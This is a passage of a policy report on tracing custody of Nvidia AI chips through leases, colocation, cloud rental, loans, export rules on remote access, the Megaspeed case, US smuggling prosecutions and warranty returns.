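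The obstacles are mostly commercial. An integrator may not want Nvidia to see its customer list, and an operator may not want either company to see its floor plan. Trust is also a problem. An operator that controls a machine can make ordinary software return a false serial number, and people can tamper with labels, as the Super Micro case shows. Attestation would be better evidence, but the auditor would need a record connecting the chip's key to the serial number on the invoice.

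The build record is easiest to preserve when the server ships. The integrator could send the buyer a file listing the serial numbers of the server and its eight GPUs, and the buyer could pass it on when reselling the server. Some large customers probably receive such files already. A small company that buys a used server from a broker is more likely to get a photograph of the front panel and a line on an invoice.

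## Who holds a chip that is leased, colocated or rented out?

Who "holds" a leased, colocated or rented chip depends on the contracts between its owner, operator and users, and those contracts can change without anyone touching the chip. An operator with a complete and accurate list of serial numbers may not own the chips on it or know who is using them.

### Four arrangements

In an equipment lease, a finance company buys servers and an operator pays to use them for a fixed term, typically a few years. The finance company, or lessor, keeps title. It may never see the hardware, but the lease usually includes a schedule describing the servers, sometimes by serial number, and a clause that forbids the operator from moving them without permission. When the lease ends, the operator returns the servers, extends the lease or buys them.

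In colocation, the provider supplies floor space, electricity, cooling and a network connection, and the tenant brings its own servers, often in a locked cage. The provider knows how much power the tenant uses and who has signed in, but it generally has no reason to know which chips are in the servers.

In a cloud rental, the provider runs the machines and the customer logs in remotely. The provider may own or lease the machines, and may keep them in someone else's building. A customer who rents a whole server can usually read its GPUs' serial numbers with Nvidia's software, but one who only sends questions to a model can't tell which chip processed them or which country it was in.

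A middleman can also rent a block of capacity from a cloud provider and resell it in smaller pieces under its own name. The provider's billing records then list the middleman, and only the middleman's records identify the users. Hardware resellers hide buyers from manufacturers in much the same way, but a middleman reselling cloud capacity can change its customers in minutes.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who houses the chip | Who operates it | Who uses it |
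|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment lease | Lessor | Operator or its landlord | Operator (the lessee) | Operator or its customers |
| Colocation | Tenant | Landlord | Tenant | Tenant or its customers |
| Cloud rental | Provider or its lessor | Provider or its landlord | Provider | Customer |
| Resale of rented capacity | Provider or its lessor | Provider or its landlord | Provider | The middleman's customer |

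A chip can be leased, colocated and rented out at the same time. Suppose that in 2025 a London fund leased 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian operator, which installed them in a colocation building in Johor. The operator rents 800 of them to a middleman in Singapore, who sells the capacity to an AI startup in Shanghai. The fund has the serial numbers, the landlord has the address, the operator has the rack map and the middleman has the startup's name, but nobody necessarily has all four pieces of information.

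### Loans secured on GPUs

An operator can also borrow against chips it owns. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, raised $2.3 billion this way in August 2023 from lenders led by Blackstone and Magnetar, with Nvidia H100s as collateral. In such a loan, the operator keeps title and custody, but the lender may seize the chips if the operator stops paying.

A careful lender wants to know that its collateral exists, so it may ask for serial numbers, site addresses, proof of insurance, regular reports and the right to inspect. It may also ask for the borrower's main customer contracts, because those customers' payments repay the loan. A lender with all these documents would have a better custody record than most governments do, covering both the hardware and its largest users.

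Loan agreements are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how many lenders collect serial numbers. US law does not require them to. An American lender normally makes its claim public by filing a short notice with a state office, and the notice may describe the collateral only as all of the borrower's assets. A lender has little reason to visit a borrower who pays on time and stops monitoring the borrower once the loan is repaid, and a buyer who pays cash has no lender.

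If the borrower defaults, US law lets the lender take the equipment or disable it in place, if it can do so without a breach of the peace. In other countries, the lender's rights depend on local law. A bank has no use for 10,000 GPUs, so it will probably sell them to another operator, perhaps one willing to take over the same building. The chips could then have a new owner, operator and users within a week without leaving their racks.

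### Which changes count as transfers

Export law covers only some of these events. Taking out a loan or changing landlords does not normally count as an in-country transfer, because the end user and end use stay the same. The table assumes that the chips stay in Malaysia throughout.

| Event | In-country transfer? | Where a record may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Lessor takes servers back and leases them to another operator | Yes, there is a new end user | Both leases; a license application |
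| Operator borrows against its servers | No | Loan file |
| Lender seizes servers and sells them to another operator | Yes, there is a new end user | Loan file, sale contract; a license application |
| Investor buys the company that owns the servers | Probably not, since the same company still runs them | Company register |
| Middleman replaces one Singaporean customer with another | No | Middleman's billing records |
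| Operator starts supplying Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing | Yes, under the November 2026 rule | License application; billing records |
| Operator supplies Chinese companies with less than that | Not under the new control | Billing records |

The purchase of a whole company is easy to overlook because its chips keep the same registered owner and address. If a Beijing company bought the Malaysian operator, any later sale of chips to that operator would need a license because of its new parent. The new control would apply to the chips already in Johor only if the operator then supplied enough computing to its parent or to other companies from embargoed countries.

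### Why remote use was not an export

Export controls apply mainly to things that someone sends abroad, such as hardware or software. A customer who rents an H100 receives neither, but sends in data and instructions and gets back results. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing grid or cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also took the view that a foreigner could use a commercial program hosted on an American server without anyone exporting it, provided the user could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

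The position became harder to defend once the chips needed licenses. From November 2023, a Beijing company needed a license to buy H100s for its own site in Singapore, but not to rent the same chips from a Singaporean company. BIS narrowed this gap a little in May 2025 by warning that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would train AI models for Chinese companies for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training was still allowed.

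### Section 744.24

The November rule closes much of the gap by adding section 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they are for a data center that will supply significant computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country. The requirement also covers indirect supply, such as through a middleman. BIS decides applications case by case.

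The section covers exporting chips and moving them or changing their use abroad, so it appears not to apply to chips that an American company buys and runs inside the United States. A Chinese company could presumably still rent those chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate TPP. That is roughly 760 H100s with a TPP of 15,832 each, or 95 eight-GPU servers. Reaching the limit takes only about 300 of the newer GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 rack, since each performs about 10,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 40,000. Five of those 72-GPU racks exceed the limit and would cost about $16 million at the price Indosat paid for its Blackwell racks.

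TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for a year would stay below it and use about 6.1 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on a comparable chip to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. Leading developers now use far more, but a customer could still do serious work without anyone needing a license.

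BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a customer's chips between two of its buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two such sites with 400 H100s each would count as one site with 800. A customer who rented 700 chips from each of three unrelated companies might still avoid the limit, because each company would know only about its own 700.

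The control also covers later changes of use. Suppose the Johor operator bought its chips for Malaysian customers and took on the Singapore middleman a year later. The 800 H100s that end up serving Shanghai have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so this change would now need a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the data center's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must obtain it, so a second or third owner is as responsible as the first.

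The operator is less obvious in a colocation building. The landlord runs the building, but the tenant is the more natural candidate because it runs the servers and supplies the computing. The tenant's contract is with a company in Singapore, so whether it "knows" about Shanghai depends on what it has asked and what it has chosen not to ask. BIS expects data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

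A foreign-made machine containing US-origin chips does not qualify for the de minimis exemption from US export controls if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

One large exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS says that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That seems reasonable for the software, but the same servers can also train a language model. Checking the exemption therefore requires checking what the servers run, perhaps through an audit of the provider, and a custody record would not be enough.

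The 90-day period for data centers already supplying this much computing ends on February 17, 2027. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that needs more American chips, but weaker for one with a full building and no plans to expand. Indosat may be affected. Its 2,304 GPUs were reportedly used by a startup in Shanghai, and if they have the speed given above, they total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold.

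### The government's reasons and the industry's objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Chinese companies already needed a license to take delivery of advanced chips anywhere in the world, but renting gave them much the same computing. The rule lists uses that BIS fears, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS adds in its press release that advances in cloud computing have made remote access increasingly practical. The argument is convincing for training, because a model turns out the same whoever owns the data center. It is less convincing for a Chinese drug company or carmaker that rents 800 H100s for ordinary research, since the only use-based exemption is for recommender systems.

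Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "contestable", and Wiley says US export controls did not bar this kind of remote access before the rule. Both firms write for companies with money at stake. But BIS did take the positions of 2009 and 2014, and operators signed long contracts while those were its stated view. Those operators have a fair complaint if officials now treat the same contracts as evidence of wrongdoing.

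Companies may also object to BIS's counting method. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key subjects for public comments. It suggests that operators consider separating computing for embargoed-country customers from the rest of their business. An operator whose software spreads every customer's work across several sites might have to redesign its network to do this.

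Companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of findings by the chip research firm of that name. The figure covers less than three weeks, and some of the delayed business may return once licenses arrive. The government would also count some of the loss as a success, since it meant to stop Chinese developers from renting these chips.

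SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their finished models overseas. The threshold applies to both activities, but a company can run copies of a finished model at many unconnected sites with a few hundred chips each, which is much harder to do with training. If Chinese customers spread out like this, more of the world's rented chips would fall below the threshold at which anyone has to apply to BIS.

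### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company under US criminal investigation, is the subject of two different suspicions. According to Public Trust Tracker, it is suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. According to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), it is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to them. Shipping the chips to China without a license would have been illegal, and an inspector with the right serial numbers could show that they were gone. If Chinese companies only used the chips remotely, every chip would still be in its rack, and the arrangement may well have been lawful at the time.

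Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At the price Indosat paid, that would buy about 275,000 Blackwell GPUs, though the reported deals do not show how many chips arrived.

The fullest official account is the U.S. *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed for an end-use check and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

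How the case changed hands is in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce's inquiry stopped after the lawyer intervened. Public Trust Tracker dates the contact to August 2025 and notes that most of this account comes from unnamed officials. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had found no diverted chips on its visits to Megaspeed's sites and that Megaspeed was running a commercial cloud of a kind US rules allowed. Megaspeed confirmed to Newsweek that Huang left on August 30, 2025 and has no role there now (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). Singapore has been investigating Huang and the company since February 2025 over possible false declarations related to server purchases.

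Investigators have made few findings public. By December 1, 2026, neither US department had announced charges or said that chips from Megaspeed had reached China.

Nvidia's defense could be accurate without settling the question of remote access. Finding every server in place is good evidence against smuggling, but it does not show who is logged in. To learn that, investigators would need contracts and billing records from Megaspeed and any middlemen among its customers, and those records could be out of date within days. If a data center replaced a Singaporean customer with a Chinese one the week after an inspection, a register of serial numbers, owners and addresses would not change.

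## How do used and diverted chips reach new buyers?

Most sales of second-hand AI hardware are probably legal. The illegal trade uses many of the same channels, including brokers, small resellers and freight companies, and produces similar paperwork.

### The lawful market for used accelerators

The sellers are cloud companies replacing old servers, operators that have closed or lost a large customer, finance companies whose leases have ended, and distributors left with canceled orders. An operator with 500 servers to sell usually wants to clear the space by selling them all to one buyer, so it offers the whole lot to a few brokers or IT asset disposition companies and takes the best bid. The winning bidder splits the lot, selling whole servers to small cloud companies and universities, and single cards through online marketplaces such as eBay. If an operator goes bankrupt, an auctioneer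 may sell the hardware instead.

Some brokers find a buyer, add a margin and have the seller ship directly, so an invoice can name a company that never had custody of the goods.

A large lot normally comes with a contract, a spreadsheet of serial numbers or asset tags, test results, and the seller's assurance that no lender has a claim on the equipment. A single server may come with a few photographs and a one-line invoice. Either way, the buyer rarely sees the earlier invoices, because the broker doesn't want to reveal its supplier.

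Brokers mostly quote prices for large lots in private, and much of the hardware advertised publicly never sells at its asking price, but two known deals give a rough benchmark. Indosat's Blackwell racks cost about $43,000 per GPU, including everything else in the rack, and each GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. A buyer who cared only about that speed would therefore pay about $17,000 for an H100 and its share of a server. New servers in a 2024 order, now part of a US prosecution, cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per GPU if each held eight. By this measure, the new generation halved the value of the old one. The old chips also use more electricity for the same work, which lowers their value further.

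Both deals predate 2026, and actual used prices can be well above or below the benchmark. A Blackwell rack needs liquid cooling and far more power than many buildings can supply, so some buyers can only use older servers. A used server that can arrive next week is also worth more when new chips have a waiting list.

Used chips reach the market in waves because operators bought them in waves. Many ordered H100s during the 2023 rush, and three-year leases from that year end in 2026. An operator short of power has to remove old racks before it can switch on new ones, so the previous generation reaches the market some months after a new one is delivered. Accounting also delays sales, because many companies write servers off over five or six years and have to report a loss if they sell early for less than the remaining book value. Any office that received transfer reports would therefore get them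 in bursts, often for mixed lots that a broker had assembled from several sellers.

### Brokers in the gray market

Gray-market trade takes place outside the manufacturer's authorized channels. It may be legal, as when a Texas university buys a used server from an unknown dealer, or illegal, as when the same dealer ships one to Shenzhen without a license.

Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) gives the fullest account of the people involved. Staff from the computer hardware outlet traveled through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and filmed over 12 hours of interviews. They met users of restricted GPUs, middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, and repair shops that salvage parts from the GPUs and sometimes rebuild the cards. Several people used a Chinese idiom about keeping one eye open and one closed, which means turning a blind eye. The outlet stresses that the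 trade is simply a market in China, because the restrictions come from US law.

Some of the supply came from the United States. Gamers Nexus spoke to a Chinese national living there who bought graphics cards, removed the GPUs and shipped them to Chinese companies. One of the outlet's viewers met another smuggler, nicknamed "The Plug", who drove around several western states with a rig for testing GPUs in a Toyota Prius. Such dealers may handle only a few cards at a time. Removing a GPU separates it from the board whose label carries the serial number, so a later owner could not report that number.

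The interviews are good evidence that these roles exist, but not of how much each person sells. The outlet values the trade at billions of dollars a year.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), recounts a much larger case that The Information reconstructed from interviews with smugglers, Nvidia employees and distributors. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local shell company with a website and an email address, then rented data-center space to house the GPUs in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The GPUs went to China some weeks later.

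Grunewald and Fist also found that, in press reports, smuggled chips arrived within weeks and cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States. The Malaysian order came to $50,000 per GPU, which looks like a large markup over $35,000, though the two prices may cover different equipment. If most markups were small, sellers in China had plenty of supply and little fear of being caught.

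### The US prosecutions

The Super Micro case is the largest of the recent US prosecutions. The others involve smaller companies, and most of what follows is allegation.

**Tampa.** In November 2025 prosecutors announced charges against four people over the export of GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li controlled Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a real estate deal, and used it to buy and export the GPUs. They also allege that Brian Raymond supplied GPUs through an Alabama electronics company and that Jing Chen took part in the conspiracy (US Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025).

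Prosecutors say a group got 400 A100s into China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two more shipments, one containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other containing 50 H200s. The group allegedly received over $3.89 million from China. The A100 was a four-year-old design by then, so Chinese buyers evidently still wanted chips as old as those American operators were starting to retire.

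Raymond looked like part of the industry. Fortune (2025) reports that the indictment describes Raymond as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. Janford, a realty company, looked much odder as a seller. FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes US attorney Greg Kehoe asking what a Tampa realty company was doing sending GPUs to Southeast Asia.

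In the Texas investigation Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers, and more than $50 million from China helped pay for the scheme. Covering Katy News, a local outlet, reports that Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a reduced sentence. The court had set sentencing for February 18, 2026.

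Two other men arrested in the operation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had been charged but not convicted when the department announced the case that December. Gong's alleged partners bought GPUs through straw purchasers, who posed as the real buyers, and claimed the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the GPUs as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, is accused of helping organize inspections of the mislabeled goods and of discussing false explanations to give the authorities.

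**Thailand.** According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company, and 600 of them contained controlled chips. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China and paid over $20 million in advance. No GPUs appear to have moved in this case.

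The deal began to fail when English asked the seller, a California hardware company, to add Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly to an email discussion of the compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was Chinese and that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The chip designer then could not verify the end user. English tried again in April 2024 with a second Thai company and 500 servers, but that deal also failed. Prosecutors charged English, Zheng and Kelly by criminal complaint in March 2026.

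Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California server reseller called EarthMade Computer, on October 1, 2026. The US Department of Justice announced three charges over servers allegedly smuggled to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

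One order of 27 servers, costing about $7.6 million, went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list identified the GPUs as controlled, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). In March 2024 an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If the rest of the $300 million bought similar servers with eight GPUs each, the case involves roughly 8,500 GPUs. An FBI official claimed that Lui sold to the Chinese government, but no court has established this.

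Singapore charged three people with fraud in early 2025. According to Grunewald and Fist, they were accused of misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million worth of servers that contained Nvidia chips and went to Malaysia. Fraud is a useful charge here because it depends on what the buyers told their suppliers, so prosecutors don't need to trace every server to its final location. For the same reason, a conviction would not prove that the servers reached China.

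Prison sentences may be much shorter than the maximums in press releases. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up the Tampa, Gatekeeper, Super Micro and Lui cases and counts eleven people charged, two of whom had pleaded guilty by late November. The $974 million total includes GPUs that Hsu only tried to export, and for Tampa it uses the money received instead of the value of the goods, so it should not be read as the value of chips that reached China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) points out the difference between the two Tampa amounts.

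### How many chips reach China illegally?

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would have made up 1% to 40% of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. In 2023 they had given even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so their median estimate rose about elevenfold.

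They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times and records the spread of results. It models two routes:

- Shell companies buy from resellers. The model assumes 38 to 150 vendors in China, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month.
- Cloud companies act as fronts. The model assumes one to ten of them, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99%.

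Grunewald and Fist give a 75% chance that only the first route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that smugglers used both, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong.

The first route largely determines the median. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range gives about 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month each, or 117,000 a year in total. Sales per vendor is the least certain number, with a top value almost 60 times the bottom one. The bottom value, 17 chips a month (about 200 a year), is the average the researchers found in news reports. At that rate, 70 vendors would sell only 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the median. Grunewald and Fist go higher because the press has reported single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and professional smugglers may avoid reporters. But they also acknowledge that journalists tend to hear about the larger orders, and that the model concentrates on how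 smuggling could succeed.

The researchers also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for controlled cards. On one site, the sellers who gave their stock reported an average of about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. At those averages, all the listings together would amount to nearly 100,000 GPUs. Some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been offering the same goods. The total is also an estimate of stock at one moment, so it can't be compared directly with the number of GPUs smuggled in a year.

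Nvidia's revenue in Singapore is weaker evidence of diversion, because it is counted by where customers receive their invoices. Singapore accounted for 18% of the company's revenue in 2024, far more than local AI companies seemed to need, but Nvidia reported that less than 2% of its fiscal 2025 revenue came from goods shipped there.

Epoch AI later counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as allegedly diverted or missing by the end of 2025. This total is compatible with the CNAS estimate, but the two are hard to compare because Epoch AI's covers several years and measures computing power instead of the number of chips.

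The prosecutions account for only a small part of either figure. At $33,000 to $50,000 per GPU, the Gatekeeper goods amount to 3,200 to 4,800 GPUs. Adding the 400 from the Tampa case and about 8,500 from the Lui case brings the total to at most 14,000, a tenth of the CNAS median for 2024 alone, even though the cases extend from 2023 to 2025. Either investigators have found only a small share of the trade outside the Super Micro case or the median is too high, and the available evidence isn't enough to tell which.

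### Later findings and Nvidia's response

Press investigations have continued to find restricted chips in China. In September, Ferreira (2026) reported on an investigation that valued the trade in the billions of dollars, in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. In November, Stephanie Yang of Scripps News reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that Chinese universities on a US blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips.

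Purchasing records are a good way to find the last holder, because a public university has to justify its spending whether or not US law allows the purchase. They are less useful for tracing how the chips reached China. Nvidia sold chips there lawfully for years, so an investigator needs the exact model and purchase date before concluding that someone smuggled them. A sale to a listed university can be illegal even if the chips entered China lawfully.

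According to Faisal, Gigabyte traced servers found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia but did not know how they got from there to Shanghai. This account is second-hand, but it matches what a server builder would typically know.

Nvidia regards the failed Thai orders as evidence that its checks work, pointing out in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the buyers failed its review and received no GPUs. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off law enforcement. The checks seem to have worked in that case, but the servers in the Lui case allegedly left the country on false papers. One success is therefore little evidence of how often such checks fail.

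Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, December 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, December 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

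### When would a transfer report have been due?

Grunewald and Fist propose that the owner of a controlled chip should notify BIS when the chip changes owner or location and the change involves a foreign place or company. The table shows how this proposal would apply to each case, assuming that the allegations are true and that there is no minimum quantity.

| Case | Event that would require a report | Who would file | Likely result |
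|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Shipment of the A100s to Southeast Asia | Janford | False report or none |
| Hao Global | Export of H100s and H200s | Hao Global | False, like its shipping papers |
| Gong | Export of relabeled GPUs | Gong's group | None, since the papers called them generic parts |
| Thailand | None, because nothing shipped | Server seller, if it had shipped | Honest report naming a false buyer |
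| Lui, first leg | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur | EarthMade | Correct first stop, misleading about the buyer |
| Lui, second leg | Kuala Lumpur to China | Holder in Malaysia | Probably none |
| Singapore | Shipment to Malaysia | Singapore buyers | Possibly correct about Malaysia, misleading about the final destination |
| Malaysian shell company | Malaysia to China | Shell company | None |
| Listed universities | Import into China, or a sale there by a foreign-owned dealer | Importer or dealer | None |

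In most of these cases, the person responsible for reporting is the person accused of smuggling. An honest seller earlier in the chain could still give BIS the serial numbers and the first buyer's name, and BIS could then ask that buyer where the chips were. In the Malaysian shell company's case, a report that the GPUs had arrived would have been accurate for several weeks, and a prompt inspection would have found them, so BIS would have had to ask again later.

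The proposal doesn't cover purchases within the United States. A report of Raymond's sales to Janford would have shown a real estate company buying data-center GPUs before any left the country, but Raymond would have had to file that report, and he is also a defendant. An honest report from Raymond's own supplier would have shown only a sale to a licensed distributor.

The CNAS draft requires a report only when more than 100 items classified under 4A090 move within three months. The 27 servers in Lui's order would count as 27 items, even if they held 216 GPUs. The ten supercomputers in the Tampa case would also fall below the limit on their own.

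The email about Lui's 27 servers was close to an honest transfer report. Sent about two months after the order, it identified the goods and said they had gone to China. But it went to a Malaysian official instead of BIS, and the US indictment came two and a half years later.

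## What happens to chips sent back for repair or replacement?

Chips sent for repair move between companies, and often between countries, without being sold. The operator sends back one chip and receives another with a different serial number, and whoever handles the warranty usually holds the record linking the two.

### A warranty return

Suppose a GPU module in an eight-GPU server in Kuala Lumpur develops memory faults. According to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, and the company usually replaces a defective GPU. Procedures vary, but a return through a server integrator typically goes like this:

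1. The operator takes the server out of service. A technician resets the GPU, runs diagnostics and concludes that module A has failed.
2. The operator sends the integrator the serial numbers and the diagnostic log. The integrator checks the warranty and issues a return authorization number.
3. A depot, perhaps in Singapore, ships module B before it has received A. The industry calls this advance replacement.
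4. The technician installs B and sends A to the depot. If A doesn't arrive within an agreed time, the integrator bills the operator for B.
5. The depot tests A, or passes it to Nvidia or a contractor. If A works or they can repair it, it becomes a spare or goes on sale as refurbished. Otherwise it goes to a recycler.

| Event | Record that should change | Who can update it |
|---|---|---|
| B leaves the depot | Spares inventory and return case | Depot or integrator |
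| B replaces A in the server | Rack inventory | Operator |
| A reaches the depot | Return case | Depot |
| A goes to another customer | That customer's return case or invoice | Integrator or refurbisher |
| A goes to a recycler | Spares inventory and scrap certificate | Depot and recycler |

The return case is the most useful of these records because it should contain both serial numbers. The factory's build record still lists A, and so does the lender's schedule if the operator has a loan.

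A repaired module can also cause a false alarm. Suppose A's next user is a data center in Brazil, which registers it honestly. If nobody has reported the return to the registry, A will be listed in both Kuala Lumpur and Brazil, the same pattern a copied serial-number label would produce.

Servers bought in the 2023 rush are now reaching the end of a three-year warranty. After that, an operator may pay an independent repairer or take a part from another server, and the integrator has no reason to open a support case. The integrator's support cases are the best record of replacements, so that record tends to stop at about the age when operators start selling their servers.

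### How many chips go back?

Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year from Cui and colleagues' *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which uses two and a half years of error data from the Delta supercomputer. For Delta's 1,056 A100s and H100s, that rate means at most about 12 replacements over the period. With so few replacements, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.8% a year.

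The numbers reported for other fleets are much higher, though they mostly count failures or interruptions. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The same paper records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. At Meta's rate, a cluster of that size would have had about 13 interruptions in 55 days, so the B200s were not clearly less reliable.

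*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. GPU memory alone accounted for 22.9%, and faults in the GPU's computing circuits, on-chip memory and thermal parts bring the GPU's share to about 32%.

Two other papers give rates for hardware failures in general. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of a 2% to 5% monthly failure rate, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. The team behind BlueLM, a Chinese language model, cut the daily failure rate in its cluster of several thousand GPUs from 2% to 0.1%, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025).

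The table scales each rate to 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 eight-GPU servers. It assumes that the IBM and BlueLM percentages refer to servers.

| Fleet | What the operator counted | Events a year per 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | GPUs physically replaced | 450 |
| Job on 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPU faults | 3,300 |
| Job on 32,000 GPUs | All interruptions | 10,500 |
| IBM | Hardware failures | 3,000–7,500 |
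| BlueLM, after improvements | Hardware failures | 4,600 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Unexpected interruptions | 17,300 |
| 504 B200s | Failure events | 22,400 |

Most of the gap between the first row and the others probably exists because the operators counted different things. In a large training job, thousands of GPUs work in sync, so one fault can stop them all, and the operator logs an interruption even if the GPU recovers. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance. Some of the remaining failures would have needed only a reset, and others were in cables, network cards or software.

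Real differences in reliability also affect how often chips are replaced. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 gigabytes. However, newer chips are better at limiting the effects of such errors, so more errors don't necessarily mean more replacements. Operators also differ in how soon they replace a troublesome GPU.

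A custody system needs to track the swap rate, which some operators already measure. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for both its Nvidia and AMD fleets, separately from training failures. Without more published swap rates, a reasonable guess is 450 to 3,300 returns a year for 100,000 GPUs. The upper figure assumes that every GPU fault that interrupted the 32,000-GPU job led to a replacement, which is unlikely.

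If each return took four weeks, between 35 and 250 modules would be away at any moment, so an inspector should expect to find about that many missing.

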